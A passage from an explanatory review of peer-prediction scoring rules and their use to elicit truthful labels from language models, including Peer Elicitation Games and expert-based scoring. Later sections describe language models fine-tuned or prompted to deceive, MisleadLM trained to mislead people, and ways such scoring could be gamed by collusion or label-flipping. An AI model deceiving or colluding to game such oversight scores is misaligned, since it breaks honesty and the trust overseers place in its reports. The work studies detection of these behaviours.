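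Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings or asking reviewers for their beliefs before they see the item. They concede that this does not help with every kind of private knowledge. An employee who knows both whether a plan is good and what the boss will think of it can forecast the boss's opinion better than the organiser can. No scoring rule can then recover only the employee's own view, and the employee becomes at least partly a yes-man. The same problem arises when a labeller knows its peer's habits.

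Different signals must also imply different probabilities for what the peer saw, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They prove that it fails only by coincidence when items really differ, but a designer can remove it by accident. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes AI agents that tried to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. The quantity they used to score each grader was independent of what that grader had seen, so giving every student the same grade earned at least as high a reward as grading honestly. A reviewing agent rejected the scheme for that reason.

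In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues describe two ways to avoid needing the prior in advance. One is to give the labellers many similar items and learn from their reports how those reports are related. Researchers have since tried one such method on language models, a payment based on the determinant of a table of joint reports. The other is to ask each labeller to predict how the others will answer.

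### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The best-known method of the second type is Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what fraction of the group will give each possible answer. The score rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, restate the formula and use it as a training reward. Let x(k) be the fraction of respondents who gave answer k, and let y(k) be the geometric mean of the fractions they predicted for it. A respondent who answered k gets an information score of

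ln(x(k) / y(k)).

Suppose 30% of respondents say A and 70% say B, while everyone predicted 20% for A and 80% for B. Those who said A score ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41, and those who said B score ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted.

The prediction score pays for an accurate forecast of the group. If a respondent predicted the fractions r(k), it is

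Σ_k x(k) × ln(r(k) / x(k)),

which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. In the example, the prediction of 20% for A scores −0.03, and a prediction of 50% would have scored −0.08. The total is the information score plus a positive constant α times the prediction score. At α = 1 the scores of all respondents sum to zero.

A respondent can't know in advance which answer will be surprisingly common, but its own answer is the best guess. People who hold an opinion treat that as evidence that others hold it too, so they predict a higher frequency for it than other people do. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common it is.

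The labelling example shows this at work. In a very large group of honest labellers, those with the signal "incorrect" predict that 38% of the group will say "incorrect", and those with the signal "correct" predict 22%. The actual fraction is 20% if the answer is correct and 80% if it is not. The information scores are then:

| | Answer is in fact correct | Answer is in fact incorrect |
|---|---|---|
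| Labeller reports "correct" | 0.07 | −1.17 |
| Labeller reports "incorrect" | −0.19 | 0.85 |

A labeller with the signal "incorrect" still gives the answer a 0.69 probability of being correct. Weighting the columns by 0.69 and 0.31 gives an expected payoff of 0.13 for honesty and −0.31 for reporting "correct". Under agreement pay, the same labeller did better by lying. The labellers needed the figures of 90% and 80% to make their predictions, but the organiser did not use them.

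The serum also reduces the appeal of collusion. If everyone says "correct" and predicts that everyone will, each gets an information score of ln(1 / 1) = 0, while honest labellers average about 0.06. Mytsyk and colleagues prove more generally that a large group that adopts one answering rule in advance cannot earn a higher information score than an honest group.

Prelec's guarantee also assumes a very large group. With few respondents, each answer noticeably changes the fractions that determine its own score. In a group of three, an answer that only one respondent gives has a frequency of 33%, however odd it is. Later researchers produced versions for small groups, at first only for questions with two possible answers, and others designed versions that don't ask respondents for a prediction.

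### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The serum scores respondents, but the same comparison can also choose an answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most wrongly said yes, presumably because it is a large, famous city in the state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. The yes voters expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and the no voters also expected most people to say yes. The actual yes vote was lower than predicted, so the rule correctly selected "no".

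Two possible worlds illustrate why the rule should work. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes. In the other, it isn't and 60% say yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so each predicts a yes vote between 60% and 90%. In the second world the actual yes vote is 60%, below almost every prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular even though "yes" has the majority.

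The proof for two answers follows the same steps. People who vote for an answer think it is more likely to be true than people who vote against it do. By Bayes' rule, an answer therefore gets a larger share of the vote in a world where it is true than in one where it is false. Each person predicts an answer's vote share by averaging its shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely they think each world is. The average prediction for the true answer is therefore lower than its actual vote share, unless everyone is already certain.

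Confidence ratings can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues constructed idealised versions of the Philadelphia question and one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The respondents reason perfectly from different starting beliefs:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
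| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical for both questions, so any method that uses only those must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The predictions distinguish the two questions.

Prelec and colleagues then tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items that also had confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The art judgments illustrate how the gain arises. Most artworks are cheap, so a professional unfamiliar with a piece tends to guess low. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional recognised that it was worth more than $30,000 about 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10%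 of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

The size of the gain depends on the questions. The rule cut errors by 48% on the capital-city questions, which all named a state's largest city and so invited the Philadelphia mistake. It cut errors by only 14% on the general-knowledge questions, which the researchers chose from a pilot study so that the majority was wrong about as often as it was right. The cut was smaller partly because most predictions were close to 50%, which gives the rule little information. On ordinary questions, where the majority is usually right, the rule has fewer errors to correct.

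The rule also needs more conditions when there are three or more possible answers, because several of them can get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues then weight the votes by how each group of voters predicts the others, which finds the right answer only if those who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than everyone else does. The rule tolerates some careless predictions. If respondents find the task too hard and predict an even split, the result moves towards a plain majority vote. A respondent could also deliberately predict a low vote for the answer they want to win, which is one reason to pay people with the truth serum.

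### What "truthful" means here

These guarantees all assume that respondents work out which report earns the most, or act as if they had, and that they trust the organiser to calculate the scores as promised. Miller and colleagues worried that few reviewers could check the mathematics, and that an honest reviewer who got a bad result might blame honesty for it. The guarantees also assume that respondents share a prior. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and prove that a large and varied pool of participants can make honesty approximately an equilibrium without a shared prior.

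The signals must also be linked, and in the theorems the link is a hidden state of the world, such as the quality of a product. But the calculations work equally well if the hidden state is something else that influences everyone's opinion, such as attractive packaging or the neat handwriting in the exam-grading example. Miller and colleagues suggest defining a product's type by the share of good ratings it gets, so that 70% of people like a type 7 product.

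In these theorems, a truthful report therefore states what the respondent believes, which may be false. Suppose answer A in the 30% example is a rumour that has spread further than people realise. Those who believe it still earn 0.41, and the surprisingly popular rule selects it even though the other 70% know it is false. Prelec and colleagues claim only that their rule finds the best answer given the respondents' evidence, which can be incomplete or misleading. Mytsyk and colleagues note the same limitation for language models, whose signals in their setup come from beliefs acquired in training. If a whole group holds the same false belief and expects everyone else to hold it, the false answer is exactly as common as predicted, and the reports don't reveal the error.

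## A game among several models: Peer Elicitation Games

The truth serum requires a forecast from every respondent and a large group. A payment rule can work without either if the players label many similar items, because their reports then show how their judgments are related. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds a game for language models on such a rule. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, label each answer "correct" or "incorrect".

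The Consensus Game rewards its single discriminator for agreeing with the generator, even when the generator is wrong. Peer Elicitation Games (PEG) use several discriminators and compute each one's reward only from their reports. The discriminators come from different base models, so that one may detect an error that another misses.

### One round of play

Each round covers a batch of questions, eight in the main experiments. As in the Consensus Game, the generator receives an instruction to answer each question either correctly or incorrectly. Each discriminator then sees the question and the answer, and replies A for "correct" or B for "incorrect" without seeing the other discriminators' replies.

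Next, a formula compares each discriminator's labels across the whole batch with each peer's labels. The discriminator's payoff is the sum of these comparisons.

The discriminators then update their policies. A policy here is the probability that a discriminator gives to each label, for each question and answer. The update rule is called online mirror descent:

new π(v) ∝ old π(v) × exp(η × g(v)).

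Here v is a label, η is the learning rate, and g(v) is the rate at which the expected payment rises as the discriminator puts more probability on v. Labels with a higher g(v) therefore gain probability. The models run only at the start, to supply the initial probabilities. The updates for all the benchmarks took under 20 seconds on one graphics card.

Finally, the three discriminators vote, and the generator receives the majority label. It earns 1 if this label matches its instruction and 0 if it does not, and it updates its policy by the same rule. A generator told to answer correctly therefore learns to favour answers that the discriminators accept, even when their majority vote is wrong.

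### The determinant payment

The formula in the second step comes from *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019). It rewards a player for how much its reports reveal about a peer's reports. The standard measure of this is Shannon's mutual information, which contains a logarithm. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that, because of the logarithm, no fixed number of tasks can give an unbiased estimate of it. Earlier reward rules of this kind needed infinitely many tasks for their full guarantee.

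Kong replaced the logarithm with a determinant. Let a be the probability that both players report "correct", d the probability that both report "incorrect", and b and c the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement. The determinant of this 2×2 table is ad − bc, which is also the covariance of the two reports. It is zero when one player's report carries no information about the other's. Kong calls its absolute value the determinant mutual information.

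The game does not know these probabilities, so it counts reports instead. Suppose two players have labelled eight answers, which the game splits into two halves of four:

| | First half: peer says "correct" | First half: peer says "incorrect" | Second half: peer says "correct" | Second half: peer says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player says "correct" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player says "incorrect" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

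The players agree on seven answers and disagree on one. The determinant of the first half is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, and the determinant of the second half is 1 × 2 − 0 × 1 = 2. The payment is their product, 8.

If the player had said "correct" every time, the bottom row would be all zeros in both halves, so both determinants and the payment would be 0. If it had flipped every label, the two rows would swap places. The determinants would become −4 and −2, and the payment would still be 8.

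Splitting the tasks into halves makes the payment correct on average, because multiplying two independent estimates doesn't inflate the result the way squaring one noisy estimate would. With four tasks in each half, the expected determinant of the counts is 12 times the true determinant, because there are 12 ordered pairs of different tasks. The expected payment from one peer is therefore 144 × (ad − bc)². A single payment can be negative, since the two halves can have determinants of opposite sign, so Chen and colleagues' statement that the payment is never negative is true only of the average.

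In the earlier example where half of the answers are right and each labeller is right 70% of the time, a and d are 0.29 and b and c are 0.21. The determinant is 0.04, and an honest player earns 0.23 per peer on average. In the example where 90% of the answers are right and each labeller is right 80% of the time, an honest player earns 0.15. Always saying "correct" was better than honesty in that example when labellers were rewarded for agreeing, but it earns nothing under this payoff.

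But a payment based on eight tasks is very noisy. In the first of these examples, its standard deviation is about 3.2, some fourteen times its mean. An honest player's average payment would be two standard errors above zero only after roughly 760 such batches, or 6,000 tasks. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies more generally how the variance of such estimates falls as tasks are added.

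### Is honest reporting the best strategy?

Chen and colleagues' first guarantee is that honest reporting is a dominant strategy when there are at least two discriminators and four tasks. This means that honesty maximises a discriminator's expected payment whatever the others do, not only when they are honest. The result follows from Kong's theorem, which requires 2C tasks for questions with C possible labels.

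The proof describes a strategy by a number s, the probability that the player says "correct" when its signal is "correct" minus the probability that it says "correct" when its signal is "incorrect". Using the strategy multiplies the determinant by s, and therefore the expected payment by s².

| Strategy | s | Share of the honest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Report the signal | 1 | 1 |
| Flip one label in ten at random | 0.8 | 0.64 |
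| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always say "correct" | 0 | 0 |
| Flip every label | −1 | 1 |

Every strategy has s between −1 and 1, so none can beat honesty. This clearly improves on output agreement, where the equilibrium with the highest payoff was for everyone to always say "correct". That pattern is still an equilibrium under the determinant payoff, because a player whose peers are uninformative gets 0 whatever it does, but it now has the lowest payoff of any equilibrium.

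A discriminator still gets the same payoff from flipping every label as from reporting honestly. If three discriminators can each report or flip their signals, all eight combinations are equilibria with the same payoffs. In four of them, at least two players flip, so the majority tends to be wrong. Even one flipping player lowers the majority's accuracy, from 78.4% to 61.6% if the three signals are independent and each right 70% of the time.

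A model is unlikely to use "correct" consistently to mean "incorrect", so in practice this may be the method's least serious problem, and the assumptions about the tasks matter more.

Kong's theorem requires all tasks to look alike to the players before they see them, and each player to use one strategy throughout. Suppose each half of a batch holds two biology questions and two physics questions. Two discriminators that always say "correct" in biology and "incorrect" in physics, without looking at any answer, would score 4 × 4 = 16, the maximum for eight tasks. Chen and colleagues address this by presenting the same set of subjects in every round, which makes the rounds alike but not the questions within them. Their prompt also tells the discriminator each question's subject. When they varied the batch size from 4 to 15, accuracy changed little, but on the three harder benchmarks it drifted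 down as batches grew. They attribute this to the greater variety of questions in a larger batch. Larger batches also make the scores less noisy, which should have raised accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also assume conditional independence, and argue that it holds because the discriminators run separately. But models that run separately can still share mistakes, and *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* describes language models as largely sharing their pretraining data. Kong's proof that honesty is the best strategy does not need conditional independence, but the vote needs it to be much more accurate than the individual discriminators.

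### Regret and convergence

The other two guarantees concern learning. Chen and colleagues bound each discriminator's regret after T rounds by

3.41 × M × √(2 × K × D × T),

where M limits how steeply the payoff can change, K is the number of tasks, and D is the KL divergence between the best policy and the starting one. Total regret grows as the square root of T, so average regret shrinks as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

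The last guarantee is last-iterate convergence. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the players' policies converge to an equilibrium in which everyone is truthful, described in the theorem as the unique Nash equilibrium. The proof shows that, in the long run, the updates reduce the total distance between the policies and that equilibrium by more than they increase it. The Consensus Game's regret bound did not guarantee that the final policies would converge.

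Both proofs assume that each player's payoff is concave in its own policy near a truthful reference policy, meaning that its graph curves downward there. However, the expected determinant payment is proportional to s², which curves upward everywhere. The honest strategy still earns the most, but only because s cannot exceed 1. The regret bound therefore does not follow from the proof as written.

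The convergence proof also requires the players' payoffs to be strictly monotone, a condition on all the payoffs taken together. Chen and colleagues assume this condition, which would not follow from each player's payoff being concave. Because strict monotonicity by itself rules out a second equilibrium, they in effect assume the uniqueness stated in the theorem.

The full game has equilibria other than honesty. All eight combinations of honest and flipped players are equilibria, as is any set of strategies in which every player has s = 0. Within a neighbourhood of the truthful policy where every player's s is above 0, honesty is the only equilibrium, so the theorem's conclusion can hold there even though its proof does not establish it. A player with a positive s earns more by moving towards 1, and one with a negative s by moving towards −1. The players' final strategies therefore depend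 on their starting strategies, as in the Consensus Game.

Players can have low regret in all of these outcomes. Players that flip every label have no regret, because honest reports would have earned them the same reward. Players that all say "correct" also have none, because no other report would have earned them more than 0. An earlier paper, *Peer Prediction For Learning Agents* by Feng, Yu and Chen, proves that no-regret learning alone does not guarantee convergence to truthful reporting. It also proves convergence under a different reward rule, Correlated Agreement, for learners whose updates depend only on their cumulative rewards.

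Chen and colleagues suggest keeping play near the truthful policy by starting from a fine-tuned model that already follows it and limiting how far updates can go. But they present PEG as a method that needs no fine-tuning, and their experiments start from ordinary public models. They also ran only ten iterations at a fixed learning rate of 0.1, whereas the convergence theorem requires a shrinking rate and describes the long run. Since the theorem doesn't cover these experiments, the method has to be judged by its accuracy.

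### Results on four benchmarks

The three discriminators each had about 7 billion parameters. Two were Qwen models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was also the generator, and one that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its larger reasoning model. The third was DeepSeek's chat model. The benchmarks were ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU, and GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The Consensus Game also used ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

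Chen and colleagues compared PEG with four other ways of choosing an answer. One ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them, another by how likely it is to judge them correct, a third by the product of these two probabilities, and the last by the Consensus Game's discriminator. The three discriminator models applied each method separately and then voted. The table also includes the best of the three discriminators judging alone before play. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

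| Benchmark | Vote on initial judgments | Best of the four rival votes | Best single discriminator | PEG vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.2 | 88.6 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.7 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 9.2 | 18.1 | 17.4 | 22.5 |

PEG had the highest score on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues report a gain of more than 10% over the strongest rival on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The gains are 9.0 and 10.7 percentage points, respectively. PEG's lead over the best single discriminator was smaller, at 4.1 points on ARC-Challenge, 8.0 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Easy.

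The rival votes were weak partly because two of the three voting models were much weaker than the third. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 82.9% alone, while the other two scored 57.2% and 59.8% and could outvote it. On every benchmark but GPQA, this one model beat all four rival votes. PEG did better without being told which model to trust, which is to its credit. But the single model's score also makes PEG's comparison with much larger systems less impressive. Chen and colleagues set PEG's result on ARC-Challenge against those of LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B, two older models that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat by more than 25 points without any game.

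PEG's GPQA score is consistent with guessing, so it is not evidence of knowledge. Guessing among four options would get 112 of the 448 questions right on average (25%), with a standard deviation of about 9. PEG got 101 right (22.5%). The vote on initial judgments got 41 right (9.2%), far fewer than guessing would plausibly produce. Scoring may explain some of that shortfall, for example if a question counted as wrong whenever the three models chose three different answers. Whatever the cause, the improvement from the vote to PEG brings the system back towards chance.

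These scores come from the preprint. The abstract Chen and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, makes the same theoretical claims and reports significant improvements but gives no figures.

### Why the labels improved

The individual discriminators' scores on ARC-Challenge rose during play, from 57.2% to 86.2% for the retrained Qwen model, from 59.8% to 86.0% for DeepSeek's chat model, and from 82.9% to 85.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started as the weakest model and finished as the best, but in their own results it had the highest starting score and the lowest final score on three of the four benchmarks.

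Truthful reporting cannot explain these gains if each player's signal is the model's first judgment. A truthful discriminator that starts at 57.2% would keep reporting that judgment and stay at 57.2%, and the vote would stay at 70.7%. Three models that began 26 points apart ended within about a point of one another, which looks more like convergence on shared labels than like payments bringing out latent knowledge that the first judgments expressed poorly.

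The update rule makes such convergence likely. Kong's theorem assumes that players label the tasks without communicating, so a player can't know which items a peer will disagree on. But PEG updates each label's probability separately, over repeated iterations on the same eight tasks, so a player learns from its reward for an item how its peers labeled it.

The eight-task example shows how strong the effect can be. The players disagreed on one answer, which the first player labelled "incorrect" and its peer "correct". If the first player switches that label, the second half has two agreements on "correct" and two on "incorrect", which raises its determinant from 2 to 4 and the payment from 8 to 16. If the player initially gave "correct" a probability of 0.40 on this item, then with η = 0.1 and all other reports fixed, the new weights are 0.40 × e^1.6 = 1.98 for "correct" and 0.60 × e^0.8 =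 1.34 for "incorrect". The probability of "correct" rises to 0.60 after one update and above 0.99 after ten, so the player abandons its signal because a peer disagreed with it.

The determinant payment also doesn't satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition of incentive compatibility, which requires that honest reporting earn at least as much as any other report for every possible set of signals. It meets this requirement only on average, over items on which the player can't anticipate its peers.

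A model that moves towards its peers improves if they are more often right, as presumably happened with the two weaker models, but gets worse if they are wrong. Chen and colleagues illustrate PEG with the labels that the three discriminators gave to eight ARC-Challenge answers, six right and two wrong, before and after play. Before play, the majority label was right for five of the eight answers, and the vote caught one of the two wrong ones, which concerned cracks in the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. After play, the majority label was right for six, but two of the discriminators now called all eight answers "correct", so the vote did as well, and both wrong answers passed.

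The determinant payment should discourage this pattern, because two players that always say "correct" reduce every player's payment to 0. But payments computed from only these eight items may be a poor guide to accuracy. If the halves are the first four and the last four items, the initial labels give the discriminators payments of 2, 4 and −6. The discriminator that received 4 had labelled four answers correctly, while the other two had each labelled five correctly. One example can't show how often play ends with players always saying "correct", but the accuracy scores can't rule it out, since they measure which answer won and not whether the labels still separate right answers from wrong ones.

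The payments could instead be used to score the players, without changing their first labels. Kong proves that this works in principle if there are at least three informative players and their mistakes are conditionally independent. The difference between two players' expected payments is proportional to the difference in the quality of their labels, measured by the squared determinant of the joint distribution of a player's reports and the truth. Suppose half of the answers are right and three players have accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%. With eight tasks their expected payments are 1.15, 0.98 and 0.29, which ranks them correctly without an answer key. A user could choose a single discriminator to trust from this ranking. But overcoming the noise would take many more than eight tasks, and a player that was right only 10% of the time would score as high as one that was right 90% of the time.

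*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2026) uses multi-task peer prediction for this kind of scoring, with the sources behind a summary as the players. The system splits a draft summary into single claims and records each source's stance on every claim. It then scores the sources with an adapted peer-prediction rule that rewards informative agreement, and uses the scores to filter the sources.

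## Training models on what their peers' answers reveal

Peer Elicitation Games adjust stored probabilities for one batch of questions without changing the models' weights, so nothing carries over to the next batch. Using the payoff as a training reward changes the weights, which also changes the model's behaviour on questions it was not trained on. If honest reporting earns a model the highest payoff when its peers are honest, this training should keep an honest model honest and move a nearly honest one closer to honesty.

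Two groups of researchers have built such systems. Qiu and colleagues, who presented theirs at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, use a small extra model to help compare the answers of several models. Mytsyk and colleagues sample many answers from a single model and score them against one another. Neither system adds outside information, so a rise in accuracy may be because the model has become more correct or because it has started to report what it already believed.

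### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Qiu and colleagues give each round three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a separate language model that predicts the target's answer. The expert does this twice, once from the question alone and once after reading the source's answer. The source earns

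log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.5 after reading the source's answer, the source's reward is ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.92. If the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. The target gets no reward in that round, but every model takes both roles, and no model knows which role an answer will play. The procedure loops over all pairs of models and all experts, and each model's score is its average reward as a source. The expert can also be rewarded with the sum of its two log probabilities, which makes honest forecasts its best choice.

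The expert's prompt presents the two models as students called Alice and Bob, shows how both answered three earlier questions, and then gives the new question with Alice's answer. A program reads the probability that the expert assigns to the exact wording of Bob's answer. A second prompt leaves Alice out. The expert never judges whether an answer is right. Because a language model can assign a probability to any text, the method also works on long written answers, where a majority vote has no identical answers to count.

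The subtracted term is what separates this score from the logarithmic payment of Miller and colleagues. In the running example, 90% of the answers are correct and each labeller is right 80% of the time. An expert that knows these figures expects the target to report "correct" with probability 0.74 before it sees the source's report, 0.78 after a report of "correct" and 0.62 after a report of "incorrect". The source's scores are then:

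| | Target reports "correct" | Target reports "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Source reports "correct" | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Source reports "incorrect" | −0.18 | 0.39 |

A source with the signal "incorrect" expects to score 0.04 if it reports that signal and −0.04 if it reports "correct" instead. Two honest labellers score about 0.013 on average. If everyone always reports "correct" and the expert knows this, both of the expert's predictions are certain, so everyone scores 0. Under the payment rule of Miller and colleagues, that uninformative equilibrium paid more than honesty.

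### The two theorems

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting by all participants and experts is an equilibrium if they share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher payoff. The first result holds for the same reason as in the earlier method: an expert that takes reports at face value forecasts best when they are honest. The second holds because a source's average score from a target equals the mutual information between their signals, and altering a signal before reporting it can't increase that quantity. As under the determinant payment, a group that reverses every label gets the same payoff, so honesty only ties for the highest.

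The second half also requires the expert to know how the participants are behaving. If both labellers always reported "correct" while the expert in the example still assumed they were honest, each labeller would earn 0.06 per item, more than four times the honest average. The experiments kept the experts fixed rather than training them on their own payoff. The three earlier questions in the prompt give the expert some chance to notice the pattern, but the theorem doesn't cover an expert that misses it.

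The other theorem, which does without a shared prior, has participants and experts draw their beliefs from a common population. With m experts and n participants, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if

m, n ≥ [16(I₀ + L₀) / ε] × log[(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ].

Here ε is the most that a participant could gain by deviating, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. The idea is that a lie tailored to one listener's beliefs no longer benefits the liar when there are many varied listeners.

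If a question has four options and nobody ever gives an option less than a 1% chance, I₀ and L₀ are each at most ln 97, or about 4.6. By the formula, keeping the gain from deviating below 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 7,500 participants and as many experts. Part of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, which would raise these numbers further. The training experiment had four participants and one expert. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything for groups that small, though it gives a reason to expect larger ones to do better. In the experiments, as expected, scores separated honest from deceptive models better as participants were added, and combining several experts tended to beat the best single one.

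### Undoing training in deception

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, rewrote them to require free-form answers and set the answer key aside. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using the answer key.

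Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about sixty times smaller. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave 120,000 pairs. The deceptive model was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

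The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also beat a baseline in which a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 10, whether the judge was the same 135M model or a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. This is surprising because the 135M model is far too weak to solve most of the questions itself.

The training probably restored the model's honesty. Llama-3.1-8B had known the answers before the team trained it to deceive, and three of the four copies that supplied the training pairs were answering normally. The preferred answer in most pairs therefore presumably came from a model that was already honest. Qiu and colleagues found that the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. If the reward had added new knowledge or improved reasoning, the ordinary model should have gained too.

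The experiment is also a weak test of whether a model can learn to exploit the score, because the team fixed the 120,000 pairs before training began. The model never got to try out answers, see how they scored and adapt. Reinforcement learning with scores computed during training would test the equilibrium more strongly.

### Why a weaker expert can be better

The scores can also evaluate models without training them. Qiu and colleagues found that the scores separated honest from deceptive models better as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They tested this with copies of a single model, prompting some to answer well and others to write false but extremely convincing answers. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts ranged from 135 million to 7 billion. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance at identifying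 the honest model when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100.

They compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies more on witnesses than one who can, so a lie does more damage and the truth more good. Suppose a strong expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.90, and an honest source raises this to 0.95 while a deceptive one lowers it to 0.85. The scores are 0.05 and −0.06. If a weak expert starts at 0.25 and the two sources move it to 0.60 and 0.10, the scores are 0.88 and −0.92, a gap sixteen times as wide.

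A less favorable explanation is that a tiny expert can only detect similarity between answers. Copies of one model tend to write similar honest answers, so a source that resembles the target helps the expert predict it. If most participants are honest, the score would just measure similarity to the majority. Qiu and colleagues tested this by using participants from different model families and by including equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and the trend persisted.

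These controls rule out simple majority counting, but honest answers may still resemble one another more than lies do, because there is usually one right answer and many wrong ones. The method depends on this difference and fails when lies converge. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once deceivers made up half the group.

The trend is also less regular than the name suggests. In another test, Qiu and colleagues set an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model against each other and counted how often the honest one scored higher, which would be 50% of the time by chance. The table gives the percentages for three of the six participant models.

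| Expert | Mistral-7B participants | Qwen2.5-7B participants | Qwen2.5-3B participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53 | 67 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70 | 44 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79 | 77 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 80 | 76 |
| SmolLM-360M | 72 | 79 | 80 |

An expert with 360 million parameters did about as well as the best 7-billion-parameter one, which supports the claim that a weak expert can be enough. But the identity of the expert mattered at least as much as its size. The two 7-billion-parameter experts differed by up to 24 points, and the 3-billion-parameter expert favoured the deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B more often than the honest one.

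In most of these tests, the deceptive models were prompted to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also tested a more natural kind of deception using MisleadLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on human feedback until it misled people without being told to. Weak experts again identified it better. No deceptive participant had more than 27 billion parameters, so the tests don't cover the much larger models for which developers most lack a trusted judge.

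### Detecting honesty and detecting correctness

A score that separates honest models from deceptive ones does not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues tested this on answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between each method's score and whether the answer was correct, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

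| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with small models, and the judge did better with large ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers scored higher than right ones on average. The best judge beat the best peer-prediction expert, so a developer with a competent judge for these models would do better to use it.

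Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to a statistical artefact of comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can explain only part of them. If a normally distributed score perfectly separated two equally common outcomes, the correlation would be about 0.80, so 0.19 mostly reflects how weakly the score separates the outcomes.

The scores are more useful in aggregate. When Qiu and colleagues averaged them over subject areas, the correlation with each model's accuracy in those areas was 0.50 overall, 0.66 in science and mathematics, and 0.33 elsewhere. It was 0.80 in mathematics alone, 0.02 in humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. The researchers suggest that participants' prior beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, which would fit their second theorem.

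The choice of expert can therefore reverse a ranking, and users cannot detect this from the scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the best. The method still needs some labels, though far fewer than an ordinary benchmark, and the chosen expert must keep working on the harder, unlabeled tasks.

### One model playing as a crowd

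Mytsyk and colleagues' method requires no expert or second model. It targets sycophancy, the tendency of language models to abandon an answer because the user seems to disagree. Training on human feedback encourages this tendency because people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one.

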